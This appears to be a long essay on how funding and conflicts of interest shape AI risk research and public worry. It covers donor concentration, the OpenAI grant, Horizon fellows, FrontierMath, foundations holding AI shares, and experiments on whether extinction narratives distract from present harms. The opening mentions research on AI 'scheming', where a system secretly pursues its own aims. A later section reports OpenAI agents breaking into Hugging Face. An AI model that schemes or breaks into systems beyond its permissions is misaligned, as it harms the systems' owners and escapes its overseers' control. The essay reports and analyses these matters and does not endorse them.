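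A recent paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, shows how this might affect results. It warns that people already concerned about AI might read too much into odd behaviour, as some researchers did fifty years ago when they tried to teach apes language. It also notes that a small, overlapping set of researchers had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. The paper takes the risk seriously and calls for stricter experiments. Better controls would help whatever the cause of the bias, and would be easier to introduce than a new set of donors.

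### What has come of the remedies

Donors have tried offering prizes to people who might change the donors' minds. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Nick Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay them. The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether large prizes work, but it shows that critics can be as vulnerable to a donor's failure as anyone else.

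Open Philanthropy completed a smaller contest in 2023, awarding $225,000 to six entries, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Several of the winning entries were sceptical, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and another that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. The largest donor therefore paid people to argue against assumptions behind its own grants. However, the prize money was about 0.13 per cent of what it spent on AI in 2024, and a prize for a finished essay doesn't give a sceptic several years' salary. Knowing which grants changed because of the winning entries would be more informative. Ahmed and her colleagues also count prize competitions among the activities that hold the community together, since people who hope to win have to learn its vocabulary and answer its questions.

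In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI worked together to find out why. The half who were worried were all specialists, and by the end their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with strong records in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.12 per cent.

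Weeks of discussion did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about this century, which showed that ignorance of the other side's arguments was not the main cause. The groups looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. When they were asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, their estimates were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent. The exercise also recorded an opinion that would barely affect an average of the views of people who work on AI safety.

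In regranting, a donor tries to spread decisions more widely by giving budgets to other people, who choose the projects. The FTX Future Fund did this in 2022, and Manifund has run its own programme since 2023. Regranting can be quick, and it lets people fund projects that a central office would not hear about. No published work seems to compare the opinions of researchers chosen this way with those of researchers chosen by a donor's staff.

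The result would depend on who receives the budgets. Suppose the donor gives equal budgets to all fifty researchers it funds, and each researcher uses the money to fund people who share her estimate. Eighty per cent of the money would still go to people who put the risk at 10 per cent, and the average estimate would stay at 8.2 per cent.

Adding funders has the same weakness if the new ones think like the old ones. If a second donor also made fifty grants but divided them equally between the two groups, the average across all grants would fall to about 6.9 per cent. If the second donor copied the first, nothing would change except that a rejected applicant could try again. That would still help critics, who would have less to fear from offending one grantmaker. Cremer's post called for breaking up large funding bodies, but a commenter pointed out that most of them are private foundations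 and asked who would do it. Another worried that funders who disagreed too much would fund work the others considered harmful.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest giving out some grants by lottery. In their simulations, when a funder chose scientists at random, methods had to vary more before a company could pull the community to the wrong answer. But they assumed that the average scientist's methods lean towards the truth, and a lottery would preserve the error in a real field where most people were mistaken.

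Most proposals for funding lotteries first screen out weak applications and then draw at random from the rest. In the example, a draw that gave applicants from both groups the same chance would, on average, bring the estimate among funded researchers back to 5.5 per cent. It would not correct for the sceptics who never applied, and a reviewer who mistook disagreement for poor quality could still screen out those who did.

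## Conflicts of interest and researchers who advocate

A grant reviewer may mark down a proposal because she disagrees with it. She may also own shares in a company that the research could embarrass, or run a campaign that depends on a particular result. All of these are conflicts of interest, meaning secondary interests that could bias her professional judgement.

A conflict is financial if the researcher, her employer or someone close to her could gain or lose money, such as a salary, a shareholding or the next grant, depending on what she concludes. Intellectual allegiance can bias people who have no money at stake. A philosopher who has argued for twenty years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone would find it painful to conclude otherwise, and so would a computer scientist who has spent as long calling the idea a fantasy. In a role conflict, one person holds two jobs that make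 different demands on her. For example, a researcher who also campaigns to prevent a catastrophe ought to announce that her estimate of its probability has fallen from 10 per cent to 2, but her campaigning gives her a reason not to.

Interests in this field overlapped from early on. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, so he had funded both a charity that warned about human-level AI and a company trying to build it.

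### Why a conflict doesn't refute a finding

Two hypothetical teams test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The first has no stake in the results. It flags 80 per cent of the dangerous systems it tests and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the safe ones. The second depends on a donor who is worried about AI, and it flags 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 40 per cent of safe ones. A reader initially thinks a new system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the first team flags it, she should put the chance of danger at 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80 per cent. If the second team flags it, she should put the chance at 90 ÷ (90 + 40), or 69 per cent.

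So the conflict of interest weakens the second team's warnings as evidence, but they would be worthless only if the team raised them equally often about safe and dangerous systems. The conflict also makes some findings more credible. If the second team calls a system safe, the chance that the system is dangerous drops to 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the first team does, because the second team so rarely calls a dangerous system safe.

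Nobody knows these percentages in real disputes, so a conflict of interest is a reason to examine the methods and data. If others can repeat the test and get the same answer, who paid for it matters much less. Late disclosure does harm even when the result is correct, because readers treat the second team's report as if it came from the first.

### How much sponsorship matters in medicine

The best measurements of how sponsorship relates to research findings come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies without company sponsorship favoured a drug,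 about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The results for harmful side effects came from only four papers and were too imprecise to be useful.

The ratio was slightly higher, at 1.34, for favourable conclusions, and the sponsored studies' conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. Yet the sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment, and Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard checks of method can't explain. A company can, for instance, test its drug against a weak rival. But it may also be good at choosing which drugs to test, in which case part of the difference isn't bias. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

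Sponsors also influence which topics researchers study. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed studies of this influence in 2018 and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Internal documents from some industries showed that companies backed research topics that supported their legal and political positions.

Applying the figure of 1.27 to philanthropy would be a mistake, because a drug company wants its drug to work, while it's often unclear what result an existential-risk donor wants. An alarming finding about AI confirms that the donor chose an important cause, and a successful safety technique shows that the grants are working. A donor might be pleased with either, and would perhaps be least pleased with a finding that the danger was never serious.

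The gap between results and conclusions may carry over better, since anyone can write a summary that claims more than the data support. Someone could test this by giving readers the results of AI safety papers without the funders' names and asking whether the published conclusions follow. Nobody seems to have compared philanthropic, company and government funding in this way. Fabbri's finding about topics carries over most directly, because existential-risk donors openly choose topics and their programmes exist to do so. Their influence on topics is therefore much more certain than any bias in the results.

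### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the $30 million grant that some people in the field later regretted. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, at a time when most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from that partnership.

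The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the organisations most worth getting close to. It didn't identify the advisers who gave that opinion, so it is unclear whether Amodei and Christiano were among them.

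Karnofsky had no obvious financial conflict in 2017, since OpenAI was a charity and had no shares. Later, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, the Amodeis left to help found Anthropic, and Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who became Anthropic's president. He has since disclosed a financial interest in both companies through her, which he could not have disclosed when he recommended the grant because it did not yet exist.

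Open Philanthropy also had reasons to fund OpenAI that would have appealed to a funder with no ties to it. It thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. OpenAI did become extraordinarily important, so that part of its reasoning has held up well. In an interview quoted in the forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

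The personal ties could have led Open Philanthropy to trust OpenAI too much or helped it understand OpenAI better than other funders did, and it isn't clear from the ties alone which happened. Open Philanthropy planned to ask afterwards whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. A detailed public answer would be much better evidence about the grant than information about who lived together.

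### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* noted that in October 2023 Politico traced how organisations linked to effective altruism were gaining influence over AI policy in Washington and London. One target of criticism was the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them while they work for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments or think tanks. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for its first class.

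Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He complained, in comments quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress, where they might write its rules. "Industry" is a loose description of Horizon's backers. Open Philanthropy was a foundation, and its grantees included critics of AI companies. But it had also funded OpenAI, and some fellows had come straight from large AI companies.

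Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that he had run the programme independently from the start. Fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. It also denied screening applicants for their beliefs. Some fellows' projects had little to do with extinction. One fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests, and others worked on checking AI tools for unfairness.

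Zwetsloot's reply is a good answer to the charge that donors gave the fellows orders, but a weaker one to the worry that a donor can influence policy just by choosing which kind of expert Congress gets for free. An office that receives an AI specialist will probably do more on AI than one that doesn't, whatever the specialist thinks. But the same objection applies to scientific societies, which have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. A rule that barred fellows from working on any subject their funders cared about would end nearly all such programmes.

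Horizon's later finances are less concentrated than the early criticism suggested, but also less transparent. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through two large charities that manage giving accounts for other donors, whom the filings don't have to name. A senator could therefore trace only part of the money paying for her AI adviser.

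### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures AI progress. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI systems on very hard mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them, when the previous best was 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

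Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them didn't know.

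A contractor's complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, made the matter public. It argued that most contributors had believed the problems and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. More than 60 mathematicians had helped, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A mathematician who thought AI was advancing too quickly might have refused to work for OpenAI, but could not make that choice because Epoch had not disclosed the funding. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they took part.

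None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The company could have had the answers without training o3 on them, and the withheld solutions let Epoch test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers no developer had. But people who read about the o3 score in December thought the test was independent, so they had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the answers.

Epoch's disclosures are now much fuller, and they show that it depends far more on an existential-risk funder than on OpenAI for donations. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) totalling about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, roughly 96 per cent of all the donations for which the page gives an amount. The page also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as clients, but doesn't list how much they paid. Epoch says it wants full editorial independence over published work,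 and it doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares so that it will have more money in the situations where its work matters most. That reasoning is sensible, but the shares give Epoch a small financial interest in AI doing well, and investors read its measurements.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including the AI safety group Redwood Research. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient had given Redwood the grant the previous November. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from the evaluation group METR. Coefficient's Alexander Berger defended philanthropy's part in this work, arguing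 that governments move slowly and, of the AI companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

More and more of the philanthropy may come from AI shares. TNW argues that if their price fell, the money for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew. It is plausible that the money would shrink, but less clear that the case would grow, because a crash would also leave the companies with less to spend on building more powerful systems. Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014 came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, so TNW's argument applies more to future funding than to present funding. Money from AI shares also carries less risk for people who have already received grants than FTX's money did. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the argument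 that nobody would claw back donations made from honestly earned shares.

Moskovitz already has a connection of this kind. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive as a result. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz answered that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Berger added that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient.

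Those replies deal with personal enrichment, but a foundation also has an interest in its shares going up, because it then has more to give away. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. A stake of that size would have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation, and a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation about $770 million, more than twice what Coefficient spent on AI in 2025.

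Bass says the money buys both reassuring safety reviews of Anthropic and frightening journalism about AI, and that both raise the company's value. Each could happen, but a theory that counts both reassurance and alarm as signs of corruption is very hard to test. METR refuses payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. In the OpenAI investigation, a funder with a stake in Anthropic would have had a reason to want harsh findings, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. A fair test would be whether METR is more lenient with Anthropic's models than with OpenAI's when the results are the same.

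Anthropic's flotation has made conflicts of interest a much bigger question. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offering price. The company is also putting 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation's $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. The fund will be an ordinary limited company owned by Anthropic, so unlike a foundation it won't have to file public tax returns or pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use the shares for lobbying. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, points out that this structure leaves decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary. If the fund paid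 for research on AI risk, a researcher who found a serious danger in Anthropic's products could reduce the value of the fund that paid her.

### Disclosure and recusal

Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the OpenAI grant would have been handled differently. Anyone investigating a grant must now keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle any conflict, from telling the other people who approve the grant to removing the investigator from it. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. Coefficient also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests attending as an observer instead, so Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would at least need a special justification.

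Until August 2017, five months after it published the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy usually disclosed relationships between its staff and grantees. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organisation then stopped doing so by default and took down most of the old disclosures, partly to protect people's privacy. Privacy is a reasonable concern when the relationship is romantic, but the change means the public has to trust the legal team's judgement in the cases where outsiders would most like to check it.

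The rules also apply to staff, but the public summary includes no rules on the investments of the donors whose money the staff help spend. The foundation could fill that gap without exposing anyone's private life by publishing its stakes in AI companies each year.

Recusal, where a person with a conflict leaves the decision to others, works best for narrow conflicts. Daniela Amodei sits on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Two leaders of charities that GiveWell deals with have been trustees who help choose some of Anthropic's directors. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* says she takes no part in the board's decisions about those two people or their organisations. Recusal is harder in AI safety, where a grantmaker may know most of the serious applicants. Removing everyone with a friend in the field could leave the decision to people who can't judge the research. Written scoring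 criteria would help, because a second reviewer could see where friendship might have raised a score.

### Interests on the other side

People who dismiss existential risk can have conflicts of interest too. When Yann LeCun called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous" in October 2023, he was the chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building large AI models and would have lost money under strict rules on them. His salary is a reason to check his arguments against those of people with no stake in Meta, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong. Nor does a grant from Open Philanthropy make a researcher wrong to worry about existential risk.

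An AI company can benefit from talk of danger as well as from reassurance. Such talk can make its product sound powerful, and some critics think companies use it to avoid regulation. A reader may therefore have to work out which way a company leans for each statement, whereas she already knew this about the second team in the previous example.

Researchers who study AI's present harms also depend on grants, and they would lose funding if their donors decided that extinction mattered more. The same is true of malaria scientists and of nuclear specialists seeking a funder to replace the MacArthur Foundation. The microbiologists who signed a 2005 letter protesting against biodefence funding were defending grants for their own kind of work, but part of their complaint still held after their figures were corrected. Anyone who dismissed the letter because of who signed it would have missed that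 part.

### Should people who study a danger campaign against it?

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. Resigning removed a financial conflict of interest but not his allegiance to his own views, which campaigning may have strengthened.

One argument for letting experts campaign is that they often see a danger first. If a virologist believes that an experiment could start a pandemic, it would be strange to ask her to publish her estimate but leave the warnings to people who understand it less well. The cardiologist Bernard Lown wrote about what nuclear war would do to patients and doctors, and co-founded a physicians' movement against it that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. His campaigning didn't make the medical facts less true, and doctors could explain them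 better than generals could. Research can also be useless if nobody turns it into a bill legislators can vote for. And when a researcher campaigns openly, readers at least know which way she leans.

The main danger is that campaigning makes it harder for researchers to change their minds. A researcher who has told newspapers and a Senate committee that AI may well end humanity has an audience, perhaps staff, and donors who gave because of that message. If her next study is reassuring, she has more to lose than a colleague who never spoke in public. The field also can't rely on later events to show whether she was wrong. Her campaign may also damage her colleagues' credibility if politicians start to regard everyone in the field as a lobbyist.

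Organisations can have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute pays for AI safety research, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A grantee whose results undermined the case for a pause might wonder how the institute would treat her next application, even if it had never punished anyone for their findings.

Epoch avoids this conflict by not recommending policies, though its staff have their own opinions. That suits an organisation that supplies measurements to governments and people who disagree with each other. It would be a poor rule for a whole field, because legislators would then hear about the dangers mostly from companies and from campaigners who had done no research. A researcher who also wants to campaign could first publish which test results would make her halve her estimate of the risk. Critics could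 then cite that statement if those results arrived and she kept the old figure.

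## Whether worry about one risk reduces worry about others

If people can only worry so much, a successful campaign about the risk of extinction from AI could leave them less worried about climate change or biased hiring software. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry". They have tested it mostly on climate change, and the results suggest that attention is more limited than worry.

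### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) wrote that when people become more worried about one risk, they become less concerned about others, as if their capacity for worry were limited. She credited the finding to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, but their 1991 research examined whether people prefer emotional events to come together or spread out over time. They explained that people prefer to spread events out because emotional resources are limited and need time to recover. This does not by itself show that all the risks in a person's life compete for the same supply of worry.

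Weber describes more direct evidence from an experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10 each time. The second scenario included a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about the climate rose, as expected, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. In both scenarios, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

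This fits a finite pool of worry, but there is another explanation. A bad forecast makes the weather more relevant to what a farmer should plant, so he might lower his rating for politics to show that it now matters less to that decision, even if he is just as worried about the government.

### Worry, attention, priorities and action

Suppose a woman reads several articles about AI causing human extinction and starts losing sleep over it. She may be as worried about climate change as ever, but spend less time reading about it. She may now tell a pollster that AI, not climate change, is the biggest threat to the world, yet still give the same amount to a climate charity. Worry, attention, priorities and willingness to act can change separately, so a survey that measures one of them is a poor guide to the others.

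Rankings are especially easy to misread. Here are one person's ratings, out of 10, before and after she watches a frightening film about AI.

| Concern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 8 (first) | 8.5 (second) |
| Biased software | 7 (second) | 7.5 (third) |
| Human extinction | 4 (third) | 9 (first) |

She is more worried about everything, yet job losses and biased software have each dropped a place in her ranking. If 100 people with the same ratings had to name their biggest concern, the share choosing job losses would fall from 100 per cent to zero. A newspaper could report that worry about extinction had replaced worry about jobs, even though all 100 people were more worried about jobs than before.

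A ranking is still useful for some purposes. A legislator with time for only one bill needs to know which problem voters put first, and a list of problems they all find alarming won't help her much.

People who worry about a risk may also do little about it. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a danger, feel better and do nothing more. For example, farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, though they may also have needed insurance less. Even someone very worried about AI might likewise feel that she has done her part after signing a petition.

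### Climate change during Covid-19

Covid-19 was an unusually good opportunity to test the hypothesis because it suddenly gave people almost everywhere a huge new worry. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown.

Respondents' views on climate change had barely moved. Three of the four measures of how serious they thought it was showed no significant change. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When they had to choose the bigger threat to Britain's future, 43 per cent picked Covid and 42 per cent climate change. For the world's future, 55 per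 cent picked climate change and 33 per cent Covid. Nobody could have answered that question in 2019, so the answers show how people ranked the two threats but not whether Covid had changed their view of climate change.

Meanwhile, the share of location-tagged British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent to 0.064 per cent once the pandemic began.

The survey measured beliefs, though, and a person can believe that climate change is very serious without worrying about it from day to day. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, (2023) asked people in the United States, Italy and China about their worries and their attention. As attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention,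 but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early poster about the project, draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about Covid rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise as well. This doesn't quite prove that one worry caused the other, because a bad month can make someone more anxious about everything. A bad month could also hide some displacement. If it raised someone's worry about climate change by two points while worry about Covid lowered it by one, the survey would record a rise of one point.

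The poster also suggests that attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to others. As Covid came to dominate the news, coverage and tweets about climate change and terrorism fell, but those about the economy and unemployment increased. Covid also affected the economy, so journalists covering it often had to write about jobs.

Other researchers saw the pandemic as support for the original hypothesis. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* linked higher numbers of Covid cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change, and the remaining tweets expressed less fear and anger. In a follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), the link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But people may tweet less about climate change and still be just as worried about it, so this is better evidence about attention than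 about worry.

Surveys elsewhere gave mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review many of them in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis with a Norwegian panel of almost 8,000 people and found a small fall in climate concern. A study of several European countries found a rise.

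The evidence from recessions fits the hypothesis better. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* describes surveys of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, in which concern about climate change fell when unemployment rose. A limited capacity for worry could explain this, but another possible explanation is that people who lose their jobs resist the idea that climate change is urgent because they expect to pay for the remedy.

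Evidence on support for policies is also mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite survey experiments in which mentioning Covid or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about climate change alone. In a separate German experiment, the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. *Credible Threat*, which compared views of coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw either risk as more threatening were more likely to support public spending on research into it. Such support is easy to express in a survey, where respondents don't have to choose which other research should lose funding.

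Covid was far more immediate than a warning about future AI, yet months of lockdown did little to reduce concern about climate change. A few articles about extinction therefore seem unlikely to have a much larger effect on concern about the harms AI does now. But Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI's current harms are newer and less familiar, so worry about them could be easier to reduce.

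### Headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the most direct test for AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to select only convenient results afterwards.

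Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood with severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

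The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The P values are adjusted because the experiments tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would probably have looked true by luck. Researchers conventionally treat a result as statistically significant if its adjusted P value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
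| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
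| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risk seem more real to people, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are positive, though only one is statistically significant.

The exception came in the second experiment and deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, and the result only just missed significance. Critics would expect this, since a biased hiring program may look trivial next to human extinction. The third experiment did not reproduce the effect. Judging by the unadjusted P value, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. The two experiments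 also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in the second were British, and each person rated only one statement about immediate harms, whereas people in the third rated all of them.

Hoes and Gilardi also report that people were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, but they rated the potential impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. AI systems were already spreading misinformation and reproducing bias, so it is unsurprising that people thought such harms were more likely than extinction within ten years.

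None of these three measures captures how worried people feel or how much they think about a risk. The questionnaire also reminded everyone of AI's immediate harms. Someone preoccupied with extinction might not have thought about biased software all week but would still have rated it as serious when asked about it. If existential-risk stories mainly displace attention, as Covid seems to have done with climate change, this design would probably not detect that effect.

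The exposure was also limited to five headlines, which are a poor substitute for years of books, podcasts and testimony to legislatures. The effect of either could grow or fade with time. The participants were volunteers on a paid survey site, not editors, legislators or grantmakers.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, rate the importance of other problems in society and sign a petition for responsible AI development. The ratings of other problems are the experiments' closest test of whether fear of AI reduces concern about, say, climate change. The main article gives no results for any of these measures, but the data are public, so other researchers could analyse them.

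The third experiment repeated parts of the first two, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

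The experiments therefore test only part of the distraction argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out premise by premise. They also don't show that warnings about extinction lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement.

### Front pages and legislative calendars

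Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, described the setting of the public agenda as a zero-sum game, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. He based this theory on the limited room for issues in the news and in government. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the *New York Times* usually ran seven or eight on its front page. Policymakers also have limited time and money. An individual, however, can take on a new worry without giving up an old one.

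He argued that more television channels or magazines would not necessarily help, because the audience's time and attention would still be limited. When researchers let people name as many important problems as they liked, people named four or five on average. But people may care about problems they don't think to mention, so this too is a limit on attention, not necessarily on concern.

Zhu tested his theory on the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession, three issues that dominated American news between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared the counts with polls in which Americans named the country's most important problem.

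News about either the deficit or the Gulf conflict drew public concern away from the other. But news about the deficit and the conflict made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu thought this was because reporters often speculated about how both would affect the economy.

Zhu counted four of the six relationships he tested as fitting his theory. That is generous, since only two of the four were statistically significant, and so were the two that contradicted it. The poll question also favoured the theory, because when people have to name the most important problem, one issue's gain must be another's loss, as in the example of the 100 people who watched the film. Zhu acknowledged that critics had complained about this method. He also had only 16 polls, so he filled in the weeks between them by assuming that opinion had moved in a straight line.

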